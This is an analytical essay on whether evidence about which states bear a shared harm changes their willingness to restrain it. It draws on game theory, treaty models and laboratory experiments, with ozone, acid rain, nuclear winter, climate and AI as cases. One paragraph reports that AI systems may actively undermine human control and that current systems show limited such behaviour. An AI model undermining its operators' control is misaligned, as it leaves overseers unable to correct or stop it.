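# How evidence about who bears a harm changes what states want: ozone, nuclear winter, climate and AI

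## The size of a harm and the question of who suffers it

Gases, soot or technology released in one country can injure people in many others, and there is no world government to order anyone to stop. Restraint therefore depends on what each state wants, which depends partly on how much of the damage its government expects at home. Political scientists, economists and lawyers study this link mostly by examining which states push for treaties, which refuse them, and what each government believed about the danger when it decided.

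In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the band of gas high in the atmosphere that filters the sun's ultraviolet light. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, they agreed to limit greenhouse gases, which warm the planet. The United States led the world in protecting the ozone layer but rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

The United States responded differently to ozone depletion and climate change, which is odd because the two problems have much in common. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, counts seven similarities. The scientific consensus on both was recent. The gases came from everyday technology in many countries, and they stay in the air so long that even drastic cuts could not end the damage quickly. No country could solve either problem alone. Rich countries had done most of the polluting, and future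 generations stood to suffer more than the present one. The United States was probably the most important actor in both. It accounted for nearly half of the world's use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals in the mid-1970s, and for about a quarter of greenhouse gas emissions when Sunstein was writing.

Sunstein's own explanation is that the US government compared what each treaty would cost Americans with what it would save them, and cared much less about everyone else. This may well be right, but a government may want a treaty either because the harm would fall on its own people or because preventing the harm would cost little. The claim examined here concerns the first reason. It is that evidence of a harm that no state can escape, including the states that cause it, changes what governments want more than evidence of a large average harm does.

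The claim could easily be false. Governments might respond almost entirely to the size of a disaster, or to the price of preventing it. And a state that fully expects to suffer may still prefer to leave prevention to other states.

### Three questions about a shared harm

People often run together three questions about a danger of this kind.

*Total harm* is the sum of the damage in all states, whoever suffers it. If a blocked drain floods a street and ruins £50,000 worth of carpets and furniture, the total is the same whether one house bears the whole loss or fifty houses lose £1,000 each.

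A state's *exposure* is the part of the total harm that falls on it. Someone who burns garden waste makes smoke for the whole row of houses, but breathes very little of it if the wind blows away from their own windows.

*Shielding* is spending, such as on sea walls or private stockpiles, that protects one state but leaves the common danger in place. A state that can shield itself has less reason to work on the common danger, just as a family that can afford bottled water has less reason to campaign for a new treatment plant when the town's tap water goes bad.

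An average can mislead, as an invented example shows. Ten states face a total harm of 1,000. In one version, every state loses 100. In another, the two states that do most of the polluting lose nothing and the other eight lose 125 each. The average is 100 in both versions, so the two polluters could not tell from the average alone whether they would lose 100 or nothing. If the claim is right, learning that they would each lose 100 should move these two governments more than learning that the average is 150 when they still expect to lose nothing themselves.

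A *universal harm* reaches every state, including those that cause it, though not always equally. A *non-excludable harm* is one that no state can shield itself from without unacceptable sacrifice. A harm can have one property without the other. An epidemic may reach every country and still spare most people in a state that has stockpiled a good vaccine, while a toxic cloud may drift over only three countries, none of which can keep it out. A harm that "no state can escape" has to be both universal and non-excludable, and evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for the other.

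We can't tell how large a harm is from either property, because a universal harm can be trivial and a harm confined to a few small countries can destroy them.

### Rankings and two games

A government's preferences matter here mainly as a *ranking* of the possible outcomes. DeCanio and Fremstad (2013) build a game in which two states each choose to "abate" or "pollute", which gives four outcomes to rank. A ranking requires knowing only which outcomes a government prefers, so nobody needs to put a money value on a ruined harvest.

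In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The table below uses the numbers from *Foundations*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on international cooperation. Each cell gives state A's result first, then state B's, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B pollutes |
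|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A pollutes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by polluting and 3 by restraint. If B pollutes, A gets 2 by polluting and 1 by restraint. Polluting is better for A in both cases. B reasons in the same way, so both pollute and get 2 when they could have had 3.

A paper in *ISSA Proceedings 2010* gives peace, a clean environment and childhood vaccination as everyday examples. Vaccination is perhaps the weakest of these, because a vaccinated child gets some protection even if the neighbours' children are not vaccinated. The larger the share of the benefit that goes to the person who acts, the less the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

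In an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to do so. The second name comes from Rousseau's image of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. The only difference between the first table and the one below is that each state now ranks "both restrain themselves" above "only the other state does".

| Assurance game | B restrains itself | B pollutes |
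|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A pollutes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice is to do whatever B does. If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by doing the same and only 3 by polluting. If B pollutes, A is still better off polluting. Mutual restraint can therefore hold without anyone to enforce it, but so can mutual pollution, so each state needs a reason to trust that the other will restrain itself.

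*From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) describes how changing the order in which players rank outcomes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Evidence about exposure might cause such a change. A government that learns its own pollution will hurt its own people has a new reason to dislike being the only polluter, but that reason may be too weak to change its ranking. If another state's restraint already removes most of the danger, the government may judge the remaining harm to be smaller than what it would give up by cutting its own pollution, and go on polluting. This can happen even when the harm reaches everyone and nobody can shield against it.

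States may rank the outcomes differently. A state may gain so much from its own restraint that it would act alone, or it may expect to lose from a treaty even if every member obeys it. Neither state faces a prisoner's dilemma, so Sunstein wants to see the payoffs before anyone calls a treaty the solution to one.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that theorists would learn more from studying how states enforce agreements with no authority above them. That is a fair objection to using the tables to predict what states will do, but they are still useful for describing exactly what changed when a government changed its mind.

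### Five dangers that differ in who suffers

The ozone layer was damaged mainly by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once widely used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres above the ground, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. In the 2022 international assessment on the website of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, scientists list skin cancer, cataracts, weaker immune systems and crop damage among the effects of the extra ultraviolet light that reaches the ground. The loss is worst over Antarctica each spring, but the layer has also thinned over the middle latitudes, where most of the big CFC producers were. NOAA (2026) and NASA measured an unusually large Antarctic hole this year, though their scientists still expect the layer to recover later this century.

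Sulphur from power stations and factories can travel hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid rain, which damages forests and lakes. The wind determines how much falls on the country that emitted it and how much on neighbouring countries, so exposure varies a good deal even within one continent.

**Nuclear winter.** Nuclear weapons could set cities alight and create firestorms that lift soot into the upper atmosphere. Soot that gets high enough sits above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out, and it could block sunlight for years, cool the planet and ruin harvests. As the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) puts it, a key implication of the research in the 1980s was that virtually every country would feel the effects, whether or not it took part in the war. An attacker might therefore suffer even if nobody fired back. The same committee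 found uncertainty at every step from the detonation to the harvest, and scientists remain divided about the climate effects, according to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

Greenhouse gases mix through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on global temperature wherever it is emitted. But the damage from climate change is uneven. Rising seas and tropical storms threaten low-lying islands far more than inland countries, and a few cold countries may get longer growing seasons. Rich states can also afford more protection than poor ones.

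**Loss of control of AI** means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. In the scenarios that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers, regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes between people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it in pursuit of their own goals. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. There is evidence that today's systems use limited abilities to undermine control in some circumstances, but it falls far short of showing that they could cause a full loss of control.

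It is also unsettled whether a loss of control of AI would harm every country. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, an interviewee argues that the danger concerns every nation, regardless of which one develops the technology. That may be true of the worst scenarios, but scenarios differ in how far the damage spreads as well as in how bad it gets. A government could accept that loss of control is possible and still expect the damage to stay mostly in another country.

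### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the claim would be a pivotal state changing its position after learning something new about its own exposure, while the estimated total harm and what the state would give up by restraining itself stayed roughly the same. A state is *pivotal* if the danger cannot be much reduced without its restraint.

The condition about cost matters because a cheap substitute can make a treaty attractive to a government that has learned nothing new about the danger. In *National Self-interest*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) separate the effect of cost from that of exposure. They sort countries by ecological vulnerability, which is close to what exposure means here, and by abatement costs, the price of cutting pollution. They expect a country with high vulnerability and low costs to be a "pusher" for strict rules, and one with low vulnerability and high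 costs to be a "dragger". A country is an "intermediate" if both are high and a "bystander" if both are low.

In these terms, the change to look for is a dragger becoming an intermediate or a bystander becoming a pusher, because in both cases vulnerability rises while cost stays the same. A dragger that becomes a pusher is a more striking case but weaker evidence, since both vulnerability and cost have changed and either could explain the state's new position.

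To test whether evidence about who bears a harm changes what states want, the total harm has to be held constant. When scientists discover damage in a polluting country, they usually raise their estimate for the whole world too, so a government that then changes course may be reacting to the larger total. The most helpful comparison would be with a state that learned of much greater harm abroad but no greater harm at home. If governments in that position change course just as readily, the claim that it matters who bears the harm is wrong.

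A government's position depends on how exposed it believes its country is. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta point out that perceptions of vulnerability can change even when the environment has not. They predicted that China would favour much stronger cuts in greenhouse gases if it came to see its low-lying coasts as more vulnerable to rising seas. To test such a prediction, a historian would want to know what officials thought before and after the new evidence appeared, and ideally what they told each other in private.

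A signature on a treaty is weaker evidence. A state may sign because others offered it a *side payment* (money or technology that makes joining worthwhile), because its allies pressed it, or because its leader already cared about the issue.

Real cases are seldom this clean. West Germany comes fairly close, at least in outline. It changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s when, according to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered. This outline doesn't cover whether the cost of cutting sulphur also changed in those years.

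## How a state's own share of the harm changes its choice

A small model helps separate two possible reasons for West Germany's change of position: more damage at home and cheaper sulphur cuts.

Suppose that a state can make one cut in its pollution. The cut costs the state *c* and prevents a total harm of *H*. The state's own share of that harm is *s*, a fraction such as 5% or a half. By making the cut, the state pays c and spares itself a loss of s times H, or sH for short. If its government cares only about its own country, and does not expect the cut to influence anyone else, it will act alone when

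sH > c

Both assumptions are harsh, since governments sometimes care about people abroad and sometimes cut pollution first in the hope that others will follow. But the condition is a useful baseline, because any restraint beyond what it predicts must have some other cause.

In all the cases below, a cut costs 10.

| Case | Harm that one cut prevents (H) | Emitter's share (s) | Emitter's saving (sH) | Does it act alone? |
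|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two emitters split the harm evenly | 40 | 50% | 20 | Yes |
| Most of the harm falls abroad | 100 | 5% | 5 | No |
| Twenty emitters split the harm evenly | 100 | 5% | 5 | No |

In this example, a cut in emissions costs the emitter 10. When two emitters split the harm equally, each cut saves each of them 20, so an emitter comes out 10 ahead if it acts alone and 30 ahead if both act. Neither needs a treaty, because each gains from its own cut whatever the other does. When most of the harm falls abroad, a cut prevents 100 in damage instead of 40, but the emitter still refuses because it would pay 10 to save itself 5. Its refusal leaves the world 90 worse off.

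The share and the total matter equally in the condition, since doubling either one doubles sH. The effect of newly discovered damage therefore depends on where it falls. Take the emitter that suffers 5 out of 100. If scientists find another 100 of damage, all of it abroad, H doubles to 200, s halves to 2.5%, and the emitter's saving is still 5. If they find only 10 more, all of it in the emitter's own territory, its saving rises to 15 and it acts. This is the claim under test in its simplest form, and it follows almost directly from the assumption that governments care only about their own countries. We can't learn from the model whether real governments behave that way.

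A small share of a large harm can still be a large loss. If a disaster would cause 10,000 in damage, a state that bears 1% of it loses 100 and has ample reason to pay 10 to prevent it.

### Choosing how much to cut

Real states can usually choose how much to cut. In *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) apply the same reasoning to a country choosing what fraction of its economy to decarbonise. They compare the *domestic cost of carbon*, the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does inside that country, with the *marginal abatement cost*, the price of avoiding one more tonne. A country acting alone does best to keep cutting until the two are equal.

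The domestic cost of carbon is the warming caused by an extra tonne multiplied by what each degree of warming costs the country. A planner acting for the whole world would weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage in every country, and so would always cut more than a state acting for itself.

States make the cheapest cuts first, so even a state that bears little of the harm will usually make some. Suppose successive cuts cost a state 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and each prevents 100 of harm, 5 of it to the state itself. The state will make two cuts and stop, because the third costs more than the 5 it would save. A planner who counted all the harm would continue until the next cut cost 100. So a few cheap cuts are not evidence that a state cares about harm to foreigners.

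The effect of new evidence also depends on how fast the cost of further cuts rises. If the state learns that each cut spares it 9 instead of 5, it makes four cuts instead of two. But if the third cut would cost 50, it still makes only two. Bilal and Känzig similarly note that their higher damage estimates would lead to less extra decarbonisation if deep cuts quickly became prohibitively expensive. They also note that the domestic cost of carbon grows with the size of the economy, so smaller countries may not find it worthwhile to act alone even where large ones do.

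### Twenty states that all suffer and all refuse

In the case of the twenty equal emitters, all the states cause the harm and all suffer it equally. Each cut costs the state that makes it 10 and saves every state 5. The table shows the result for one state.

| | The other 19 cut | The other 19 do not cut |
|---|---|---|
| This state cuts | 90 | −5 |
| This state does not cut | 95 | 0 |

This is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Each state is 5 better off not cutting, whatever the others do, so all twenty end with 0 when each could have had 90. Even perfect evidence that no state can escape the harm would not change the payoffs in the table.

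A state's choice depends heavily on the number of emitters. If the same harm of 100 fell evenly on nine states, each would avoid about 11 of that harm by cutting its own emissions, and would do so even if no other state did.

A treaty might help the twenty, but economists' standard theory of treaties is rather gloomy. *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad, 2003) sets out a simple version. Countries first decide whether to join. The members then do what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself. A treaty is *stable* if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

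The key ratio is sH/c, a country's own damage from a unit of pollution divided by its own cost of avoiding that unit. If the ratio is above 1, every country cuts its pollution without needing to cooperate. If it is below 1, the number of countries in the stable treaty is the smallest whole number greater than 1 divided by the ratio. For the twenty emitters, the ratio is 5/10 and 1 divided by it is 2, so the treaty has three members.

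With three members, each cut saves the group 15 and costs 10, so all three cut and each gains 5. If one left, a cut would save the remaining two 10, which would only equal its cost. Kolstad's formula assumes that members who merely break even stop cutting, so everyone would fall back to 0, and so no member leaves. A fourth state would get 10 by joining and 15 by staying out, because the other three would cut anyway, so none joins. The seventeen outsiders each get 15 at no cost, and the world gains 270 out of a possible 1,800.

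Greater exposure makes this treaty smaller. If each cut saved every state only 1 instead of 5, the formula would give a treaty of eleven states instead of three. When each state has more at stake, the treaty needs fewer members, so it can more easily do without any one of them. The three exposed states still achieve a larger gain than the eleven (270 compared with 110), because each of their cuts prevents more damage. But evidence that every state will suffer more can leave fewer of them in the treaty, at least until sH exceeds c and states would make the cuts without a treaty.

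All twenty states would join if the members could threaten to end the treaty as soon as anyone left. A state that left would then get 0 instead of 90. Kolstad doubts that such threats are always credible, and this example supports that doubt, since the remaining nineteen would get 85 each by keeping the treaty and nothing by ending it.

### States that gain, and states that can protect themselves

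A state may gain from what harms the rest, as a cold country might from a warmer climate. Its share of the harm is then negative. Suppose one of the twenty states gains 3 from each unit of pollution. It does best if nobody cuts. If it alone cuts, it loses 10 from making the cut and 3 from the reduced pollution, for a total of 13. If the other nineteen cut and it does not, it loses 57, and if all twenty cut, it loses 70.

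Such a state will join only for a side payment, whose size depends on what the others would do if it refused. A payment of 13 is enough if the other nineteen intend to cut anyway, but the state can demand 70 if they cannot act without its consent. *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements* (Kolstad, 2005) describes a two-country version in which a country that benefits from warming must receive at least as much as it would lose from the agreement.

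Evidence about who suffers can therefore turn a state against restraint. A government that expected a small loss and learns it will gain slightly instead has reason to become more obstructive, even if the estimate of total harm has risen.

Shielding has a similar effect on a state that is badly exposed. In the earlier example, each of the two emitters loses 20 from its own pollution and another 20 from its neighbour's. Without a shield, both cut their pollution, at a cost of 10 each. If the first state can build a perfect shield for 4, it does so and goes on polluting, since a cut would cost 10 and save it nothing. If the second state cannot afford a shield, it still makes its own cut for 10, and it also suffers 20 from the first state's pollution. The two then lose 34 between them, compared with 20 if both had cut. If both could build the shield for 4, shielding would be the better policy,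 because they would lose only 8 in total.

A shield that stops only part of the harm can make a state's decision to cut depend on whether it trusts its neighbour to cut. Suppose both states can buy a shield for 4 that stops 60% of the harm. If the neighbour cuts, a state loses 10 by cutting and 12 by shielding, so it cuts. If the neighbour pollutes, the state loses 30 by cutting, 20 by shielding and 22 by doing both, so it shields. Each state would have cut regardless without the shield, but they are now in an assurance game, in which each cuts only if it expects the other to.

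### What a catastrophic threshold changes

So far each cut has prevented a fixed amount of harm, but some dangers may have a threshold beyond which the damage suddenly becomes much worse. Suppose that unless all twenty states cut, a disaster will add 50 to the harm each one suffers.

| | The other 19 cut | The other 19 do not cut |
|---|---|---|
| This state cuts | 90 | −55 |
| This state does not cut | 45 | −50 |

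This state now does best by cutting if the others cut, but if they don't, the disaster will happen anyway and its cut will be wasted. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Cutting is still worthwhile only if the state's share of the harm prevented exceeds the cost of the cut (sH > c), but H now depends on what the others do. If the other nineteen states have cut, the last cut prevents 1,100 of harm, and the state's share is 55. If none of them has, its cut prevents only 100, and its share falls to 5.

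The disaster has this effect only because it would also harm the state that defects. If it did not harm that state, defecting would still give it a payoff of 95.

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) models how much each country chooses to cut its emissions, at a cost that rises with the square of the cut. Every unit cut anywhere slows gradual warming and so benefits every country a little. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, each country also suffers a catastrophic loss, X.

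In his main example, twenty countries must together abate 600 units, or 30 each, at a cost of 450 per country. A country that ignored the catastrophe would abate only 1 unit, which would save it 449.5 in costs but forgo 29 in benefits from slower warming, a net saving of about 421. A country therefore abates its full 30 units only if the catastrophe would cost it at least that much.

As a group, the countries would want to avoid the catastrophe once each stood to lose 50, but a country deciding for itself would do its share only if its loss were much larger. Even if every country stood to lose 300 and knew exactly how to prevent the catastrophe, each would rather suffer it than do its share. Barrett finds that, with these numbers, a treaty fails completely to prevent the catastrophe when losses fall between the two thresholds.

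When X is above 421, countries can settle on either 30 units each or 1 unit each, and a treaty lets them coordinate on 30. The treaty can also make leaving unattractive. If X is 800 and one country leaves, the others reduce their abatement slightly, to a total of 559 units. The country that left must then abate 41 units to save itself, which is worse than the 30 it had agreed to. This relies on the remaining members committing to the lower total, an assumption Barrett defends by citing the legal rule that treaties bind the states that join them.

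All this assumes that governments know where the threshold is. If they don't, one state's failure to cut makes disaster slightly more likely instead of certain. In the twenty-state example, suppose that one missing cut raises the chance of disaster by one in twenty. A state that doesn't cut then saves 5 and expects to lose only 2.5, so the states are again in a prisoner's dilemma.

In Barrett's model, uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe hinders cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it. The countries in the model are indifferent to risk, so an even chance of losing 0 or 1,000 affects their choices in the same way as a certain loss of 500.

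The effect of an uncertain threshold on coordination is harder to determine. Barrett assumes the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 590 and 610. In his table, the loss per country at which countries can coordinate to remove all risk then rises from 421 to 8,703. The loss at which they would collectively want to do so rises only from 50 to 55.

The figure of 8,703 looks too high. To rule out catastrophe, each country has to abate 30.5 units. If a country abates slightly less, it saves 30.5 per unit in costs, but it loses 1 per unit through faster warming and raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/20 per unit. If X is the country's loss from catastrophe, it will keep abating 30.5 units as long as X/20 is more than 29.5, which means an X above 590. Barrett's own equation for a country's best choice gives the same answer. If the threshold for catastrophe could lie anywhere between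 500 and 700, the same calculation gives 6,800, whereas the table lists 11,560.

So Barrett is right that uncertainty about a threshold weakens collective action, but only wide uncertainty weakens it severely. This fits a later prediction by Barrett and Dannenberg, supported by their laboratory experiments, that collective action should survive a little uncertainty about a threshold but fail once the uncertainty passes a certain level.

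Evidence that a catastrophe would reach everyone is therefore not enough to create an assurance game. Researchers would also have to locate the threshold fairly precisely. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point, and Barrett mentions this as a possible warning sign. But the sign can be absent before a real threshold or present when there is none, and it appears late, when emissions cuts would have to be fast and therefore expensive.

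A state's share of the harm would not matter if the expected gain from prevention were infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that it is infinite if the probability of a catastrophe does not fall fast enough as its size increases. A state with a twentieth of the gain would still gain infinitely, so, as Barrett points out, every country should then put its economy on a war footing whether or not others do. Barrett's own model excludes this result, which holds only if there is no limit to how much a loss can matter. If some dangers are of this kind, a state's exposure to them should explain little about how it responds.

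### When states learn who loses most

Scientists who study a shared danger often find that some countries will suffer much more than others. Several economists have argued that giving governments this information before they negotiate can do harm.

The idea goes back to the *veil of uncertainty* described by the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. People who don't know where they will end up under a set of rules tend to prefer rules that are fair to everyone. The political scientist Oran Young applied this to environmental treaties, and *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) modelled it formally with three countries. Treaties form more easily among similar countries, and countries look more similar before the science is settled. Na and Shin conclude that early talks are more likely to succeed, and that better scientific information may even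 make society worse off.

Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, restate the model in a form that allows a small example. Three countries, A, B and C, gain 1, 2 and 3 from every unit of abatement, whoever does it. Each country's cost is half the square of the amount it abates. Each treaty member abates an amount equal to the members' combined gain per unit, so in a treaty of all three, each abates 6 units at a cost of 18.

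| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who gains what; all three join | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Everyone knows; all three join | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Everyone knows; no treaty | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 29 |
| Everyone knows; all three join and C pays A 10.5 | 10.5 | 18 | 25.5 | 54 |

Before the research, each country expects an average gain of 2 per unit. It would get 18 whether or not it joins the treaty, and the model assumes that an indifferent country joins, so the treaty only just holds.

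A then learns from the research that its costs and benefits inside the treaty would both be 18, leaving it no net benefit. If it leaves, B and C will still abate 5 units each, A will abate 1 unit on its own, and A's net benefit will be 10.5. So A leaves. B now finds that its net benefit would be 9.5 in a treaty with C and 10 with no treaty, so B leaves too. The three states' combined net benefit falls from 54 to 29.

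This is close to the controlled comparison needed to test the claim, though it is only theoretical. The total harm stays the same, and the countries learn only how it is divided among them. Their preferences change, as predicted, and C now wants the treaty twice as much as before. But C's stronger support cannot make up for A's departure. The pollution harms every country, including A, but the treaty fails because it harms them unequally.

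The result is different when countries don't know how large their benefits from abatement will be but know they will all benefit equally. In this case, Finus and Pintassilgo find that learning the true size of the benefits doesn't change the size of the treaty, but it raises the countries' expected total payoff because they no longer abate too much or too little.

Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, are more pessimistic. They find that learning about climate damage generally lowers the welfare that a treaty can achieve, whether governments learn everything or only part of it in time. A likely reason is that, under the formula for treaty size given earlier, the stable treaty is small when countries find out that the damage is severe, which is when each cut is worth most. Kolstad and Ulph (2011), in *Uncertainty, Learning and Heterogeneity in International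 Environmental Agreements*, let the damage differ independently from country to country. This increased the welfare loss from learning after joining, but under some conditions it reduced the loss from learning before joining.

In his 2005 paper on agreements between two countries, Kolstad measures how hard an agreement is to reach by the side payment it would need. If the countries have the same costs and the same expectations, neither needs a payment to agree before the facts are known. Once the facts are known, if one country gains more than about 1.4 times as much as the other from each unit of abatement, the country that gains less needs a payment. On average, the payment needed grows as uncertainty disappears.

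### How common the problem is, and whether payments can solve it

Finus and Pintassilgo (2013), in *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements*, reply that the conditions under which ignorance helps are "rather the exception than the rule". Their 2010 paper explains that countries have to be more uncertain about who will gain than about how large the gains will be, and have to turn out more different than they expected. These conditions are hard to meet together. A low-lying island state, for example, already has reason to suspect that rising seas will hurt it more than they hurt Switzerland. Learning can also help when the uncertainty is about costs. In their model, with eight or more countries, finding out who can abate cheaply raises the expected total even without payments between countries.

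Other evidence also suggests that a veil of uncertainty doesn't always help countries cooperate. Kolstad cites the economist Richard Cooper, who studied a century of public health agreements and concluded that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically while the benefits remain uncertain. A 2009 version of Finus and Pintassilgo's paper mentions Fernandez and Rodrik's result that not knowing who will win and who will lose from trade reform makes people prefer the status quo.

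If learning breaks a treaty, payments between members may repair it. In the three-country example, A needs at least 10.5 to stay. C gets 36 inside the treaty and would get 22.5 if it left, so it can pay up to 13.5 and still do no worse than by leaving. Any payment from C to A between 10.5 and 13.5 keeps all three countries in.

Under Finus and Pintassilgo's general test, some set of payments will keep every member in a treaty if the treaty produces at least as much in total as the sum of what each member would get if it alone left. Here the three members would get 10.5, 18 and 22.5 by leaving, a total of 51, and the treaty produces 54, so such payments exist.

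Payments can even turn differences between countries into an advantage. Without a treaty, A abates 1 unit and C abates 3, so C's last unit costs three times as much as A's. A treaty saves money by spreading the abatement evenly, and it saves more when the countries differ more. In the model, payments make treaties of more than three members possible when there are at least nine countries, and with ten or more, learning leads to better outcomes than ignorance. *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (Dellink and Finus 2012) also reaches much more positive conclusions about learning when it uses a richer climate model with varied regions and payments between them.

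But payments cannot remove the temptation to free-ride. With the twenty equal emitters, a treaty of all twenty produces 1,800 in total, but each state would get 95 if it alone left. Keeping all of them in would therefore take 1,900, which is more than the treaty produces. Payments help when one state has too little at stake to join and another gains enough to pay it, but these twenty states are all in the same position.

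Payments to other states are also hard to win support for at home. According to Kolstad, one of the US government's main objections to the Kyoto Protocol was that it would send money to Russia. Governments therefore tend to disguise such payments, for example by funding projects abroad that reduce emissions, or by trading a concession in one agreement for a gain in another. Kolstad cites a suggestion that Canada got a generous deal on the development of the Columbia River in return for giving the United States better support on defence.

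## What experiments show when players face unequal risks or can buy protection

In the models of treaties, each government wants whatever leaves its own country best off. Laboratory games show whether people with money at stake behave like that. They also let researchers change who bears a harm while keeping the total harm fixed, which nobody can do with real states.

Most of these experiments adapt a game that Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they may lose it all. The risk of loss was 90% for some groups, 50% for others and 10% for the rest, and the players knew which risk they faced.

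Even at 90% risk, only about half of the groups reached the target. One group in ten succeeded at 50% risk, and none did at 10%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* recounts the 90% result and then describes a rerun of that version.

The low-risk groups may have been acting sensibly. A player who pays an equal share of the target, €20, has €20 left to take home. If nobody pays, each player would keep an average of €36 at the 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. So only the 90% groups clearly stood to gain from meeting the target, and half of them missed it even though the loss would hit every member. People pay more when the risk is higher, but a higher risk raises both the total harm and each player's exposure, so we can't tell from this game which of the two they respond to.

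### When the poor face the greater risk

Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013) varied how much money players had and how likely they were to lose it. In one version, all players had the same amount of money and the same risk. The other three had rich and poor players, with the same risk for all, a higher risk for the rich, or a higher risk for the poor.

In *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (2019), Waichman, Requate and colleagues report that 87% of the equal groups reached the target, against 62% of those in which only wealth differed. Groups in which the poor faced the greater risk did considerably worse than those in any other version. Burton-Chellew and colleagues attribute this to the rich, who paid a smaller proportion of their money when they were less at risk. As the claim under test predicts, the players best able to prevent the disaster did less to prevent it when it mainly threatened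 others.

The design only partly separates unequal risk from unequal wealth. Two versions gave players both unequal wealth and unequal risks, and differed only in whether the rich or the poor faced the higher risk, so they can be fairly compared on that point. But no version gave different risks to players with equal money, so the experiment can't show whether unequal risk does any damage by itself.

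Swapping the risks between rich and poor players also changes the total expected harm. In an invented example, a rich player has £60 and a poor one has £20, and one of them has a 90% chance of losing everything while the other has a 50% chance. Their combined expected loss is £64 if the rich player faces the higher risk, but only £48 if the poor one does. The groups that collapsed may therefore have had less to lose overall, as well as having rich members who felt safe.

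The samples also look small. The 87% and 62% would fit seven and five groups out of eight, so those two versions may differ by only two groups.

### The same total harm, divided differently

Waichman and colleagues tested unequal exposure with 510 students in Kiel and Rostock. They kept the six players, ten rounds and €120 target. If a group fell short, there was a two-thirds chance of a disaster that took a share of each player's remaining money. In the equal groups, everyone lost 75%. In the unequal groups, three players lost 60% and the other three lost 90%. Each player started with €40, so a group that paid nothing had an expected loss of €120 in either case.

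This comparison comes close to testing the claim. A selfish player who would lose only 60% has a reason not to pay, because they can expect to keep €24 if nobody pays but only €20 after paying an equal share. The researchers expected the equal groups to do best, but those groups did worst.

Reindl (2022) ran a similar experiment in Vienna with 42 groups of four. Players who missed the target lost a fixed number of tokens, which was 30 each in the equal groups and 20 or 40 in the groups with unequal exposure. The total loss per group was always 120 tokens.

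| What differed between players | Waichman and colleagues: groups that succeeded | Reindl: groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 21 (38%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Exposure only | 14 of 21 (67%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Wealth only | 12 of 21 (57%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| Both, with the poor more exposed | 13 of 22 (59%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Groups with unequal risks succeeded more often than equal groups in Germany and slightly less often in Austria, but neither difference is well established. The German difference has a p-value of 0.06, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The equal groups in Germany also had little reason to succeed, because a player could expect to end up with €20 whether the group succeeded with everyone paying an equal share or paid nothing at all.

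The bottom row is harder to reconcile with Burton-Chellew and colleagues, because here the poor faced the greater harm and cooperation did not collapse in either laboratory. Reindl reports that these groups did significantly better than the equal ones (p = 0.003), but seems to have counted the four members of each group as separate observations, although they all succeed or fail together. When groups are counted instead, ten out of ten unequal groups succeeded against eight out of ten equal ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.47). Reindl's result therefore supports the conclusion that cooperation did not collapse, but not that unequal groups do better.

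The less exposed players' contributions are more informative than the success rates. In the successful German groups where only exposure differed, these players contributed 48% of the total, almost an equal share. Where they were also the richer players, they contributed about 60%, in line with their share of the group's money. In theory, selfish players in that version should all have contributed nothing.

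The rich players in Vienna stood to lose only 20 tokens, yet on average they paid more than 20 to prevent the loss. This doesn't quite prove they were generous, because a selfish player may also pay more than 20 in total. By the later rounds players can't recover their earlier payments, so even a selfish player may pay a few more tokens if that will secure the target. Someone still has to make the early payments, though, and the successful groups are by definition the ones where someone did.

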